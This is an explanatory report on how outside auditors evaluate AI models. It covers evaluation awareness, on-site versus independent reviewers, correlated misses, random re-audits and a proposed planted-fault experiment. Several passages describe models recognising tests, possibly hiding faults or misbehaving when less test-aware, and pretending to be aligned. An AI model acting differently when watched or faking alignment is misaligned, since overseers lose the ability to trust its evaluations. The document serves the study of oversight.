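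In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to make tests more realistic by imitating Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They compared their tests with records of AISI staff using it. With ordinary coding tasks, the best model identified the test only 62 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. But models still rated tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research as more test-like than real use. Better imitation may not fix this, because models rarely get such tasks in real use, so the task itself can reveal that it is a test.

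Evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to say it was in a test. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave when a scenario tempted it to. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that saying they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes another study, which found effects that differed in size and direction between models.

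A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use, but an evaluator can't assume that. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes one outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Such a refusal is more useful to readers than a reassuring score that the evaluator doesn't trust.

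How often a model mentions a test is a weak guide to how often it recognises one. In the UK institute's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36 percent of cases when it could reason first, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17 percent. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports about 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 in a different evaluation. The lower figures could mean that newer models recognise fewer tests or that they mention them less often. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's statement that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Heidari and colleagues could separate test prompts from ordinary ones by the internal activity of six other models, but this signal hardly predicted which responses would mention a test.

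If a model hides a fault whenever it recognises a test, any team that relies on the model's behaviour in tests may miss the fault, wherever the team works. If two separate teams miss it, a third probably will too, so separation does little to reduce this kind of shared miss. Other evidence, such as the model's internal activity, its training records or logs of real use, has a better chance of revealing the fault, but outsiders usually need the company's help to get it. An on-site evaluator might also build more realistic tests from records of how employees use the model.

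*The Evaluation Differential* proposes that evaluators narrow their safety claims when there is evidence that a model behaves differently in tests. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic says outside evaluators need the expertise to notice when an evaluation fails, for example because a model pretends to be aligned.

### When access outweighs shared misses

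An outside reviewer who works on site may miss fewer problems than one who works separately, but more of the problems she misses may be ones the company's staff also miss. The formula for joint misses shows when working on site is still worthwhile. In an invented example, the company misses 40 percent of a model's problems.

A separate outsider also misses 40 percent, and her misses are unrelated to the company's. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. An on-site outsider has better access and misses only 25 percent, but ρ is 0.5:

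chance that both miss = 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.21

| Outsider | Misses alone | ρ with the company | Missed by both | ρ at which she would only match the separate outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 40% | 0 | 16% | |
| On site, somewhat better access | 25% | 0.5 | 21% | 0.28 |
| On site, much better access | 10% | 0.3 | 8% | None |

The outsider who misses 25 percent of problems is clearly the better tester of the first two, but she and the company together leave more problems unfound than the separate outsider and the company do. She would do better than the separate outsider only if ρ were below about 0.28.

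If the on-site outsider misses 10 percent of the problems, then at most 10 percent remain whatever the value of ρ, even if the company also misses everything she missed. On-site review is therefore certain to find more than separate review when the share of problems that the on-site outsider misses alone is smaller than the share that both the separate outsider and the company miss.

The example favors the separate outsider by assuming that her misses are completely unrelated to the company's, which is unlikely. If her ρ were 0.2 instead of 0, she and the company would also miss about 21 percent. The outcome then depends on how much working on site raises ρ, which nobody has measured for AI.

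The value of on-site access also depends on the kind of problem. A remote tester who can't see how the company trains its models has almost no chance of directly finding a broken training environment, so nearly all the problems of this kind that the company missed would remain undetected. On-site access is then worth having even if ρ is high. But if anyone can expose a weakness by sending the model the right request, on-site access adds less, and an outsider with different ideas may be more useful.

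The calculation assumes that outsiders report everything they find. The on-site outsider who misses 10 percent finds problems that the company missed, and these make up about 32 percent of all problems. If she left a quarter of them out of her report, readers would be slightly worse off than with a separate outsider who reported everything.

### A mixed design

An overseer can combine the two methods. In 1999, GAO recommended that the nursing-home agency do a larger share of repeat surveys, start them sooner, and also improve its accompanied surveys. A similar arrangement for an AI company could start with an on-site team that has about the same access METR has at Anthropic. The team would write its own list of questions, and the company could suggest additions but not remove any.

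After the on-site team handed in its findings, the overseer would pick a random sample of its work for a second team to repeat. The second team would get the same saved model and any internal material it needed, but not the findings of the company or the on-site team. It would choose its own methods. If it used an AI model to read long records, that model should come from a different family.

Neither the company nor the on-site team should know in advance which work the second team will repeat. This would give the on-site team a reason to be careful throughout, as the random rechecks did in Gujarat.

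For example, suppose the on-site team tests 300 types of harmful request and concludes that the model's safeguards hold for all of them. The second team rechecks 60 types. If it breaks the safeguards for 12, the on-site team probably missed a weakness in about a fifth of the types it cleared. If the second team breaks none, the upper limit on that share is 3 ÷ 60, or 5 percent, by a rough statistical rule. This limit covers only weaknesses the second team can find, so it excludes any blind spots the two teams share.

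A second team wouldn't have to take anything off the premises, which may reassure companies worried that it would double the number of outsiders who could leak their secrets. METR's and Redwood's testers used OpenAI's devices, which CNA says never left the premises. A repeat team could do the same and still be independent, provided nobody showed it the earlier findings. This design would be harder to apply to interviews, because an employee who has already answered a question may repeat the same answer.

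The second team could also check repairs. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. A public report on the mixed design should at least give the number of problems each team found, the number both found, and the areas neither could check.

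### An experiment with planted problems

Researchers could extend the experiment suggested earlier, in which they hide 20 faults in a model, to measure the effect of access as well as teamwork. Some faults would leave traces only in the training records, and a tester could expose others by asking the right question. A few would not show up when the model detected a test.

The researchers would then assign outside teams at random to four groups:

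| | Works alone | Works with company staff |
|---|---|---|
| Can only send the model requests | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Can also see internal records | Group 3 | Group 4 |

In real audits, access and teamwork often occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Here, comparing the rows would show the effect of access, and comparing the columns would show the effect of teamwork.

Other company staff would search the model without outside help. The researchers could then calculate ρ between the staff's misses and those of each outside team. Every team would hand in its findings before the company saw them, and a final report after the company had commented. Any problem that appeared only in the initial findings would be one the team had found and then dropped.

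The experiment would need many teams, because problems that the same team searches for are not independent trials. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports in its full title that correcting for this kind of clustering "killed" its own planted-defect result in AI code review. Both arms of its comparison used the same eight cases.

Suppose the correlation between one team's misses on any two problems is 0.2. By the formula for the effective number of reviewers, 20 problems then provide only as much information as 20 ÷ 4.8, or about 4, independent ones. The researchers would need about 36 teams with each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 40 to 25 percent, but only about 7 with each to detect a fall from 40 to 10 percent.

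There may not be 72 qualified human teams in the world, so researchers could start with AI auditors and confirm the main result with a few human teams. AI auditors could help measure the effect of access but would be less useful for studying teamwork, since they are unlikely to become friends with the company's staff.

Planted problems may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and teams that know they are in an experiment may search harder than usual. A short experiment also can't show how a year in the same office affects an evaluator. To study that, an overseer could have a few company employees plant a harmless problem every few months without telling the embedded team, and record whether the team becomes less likely to find them.
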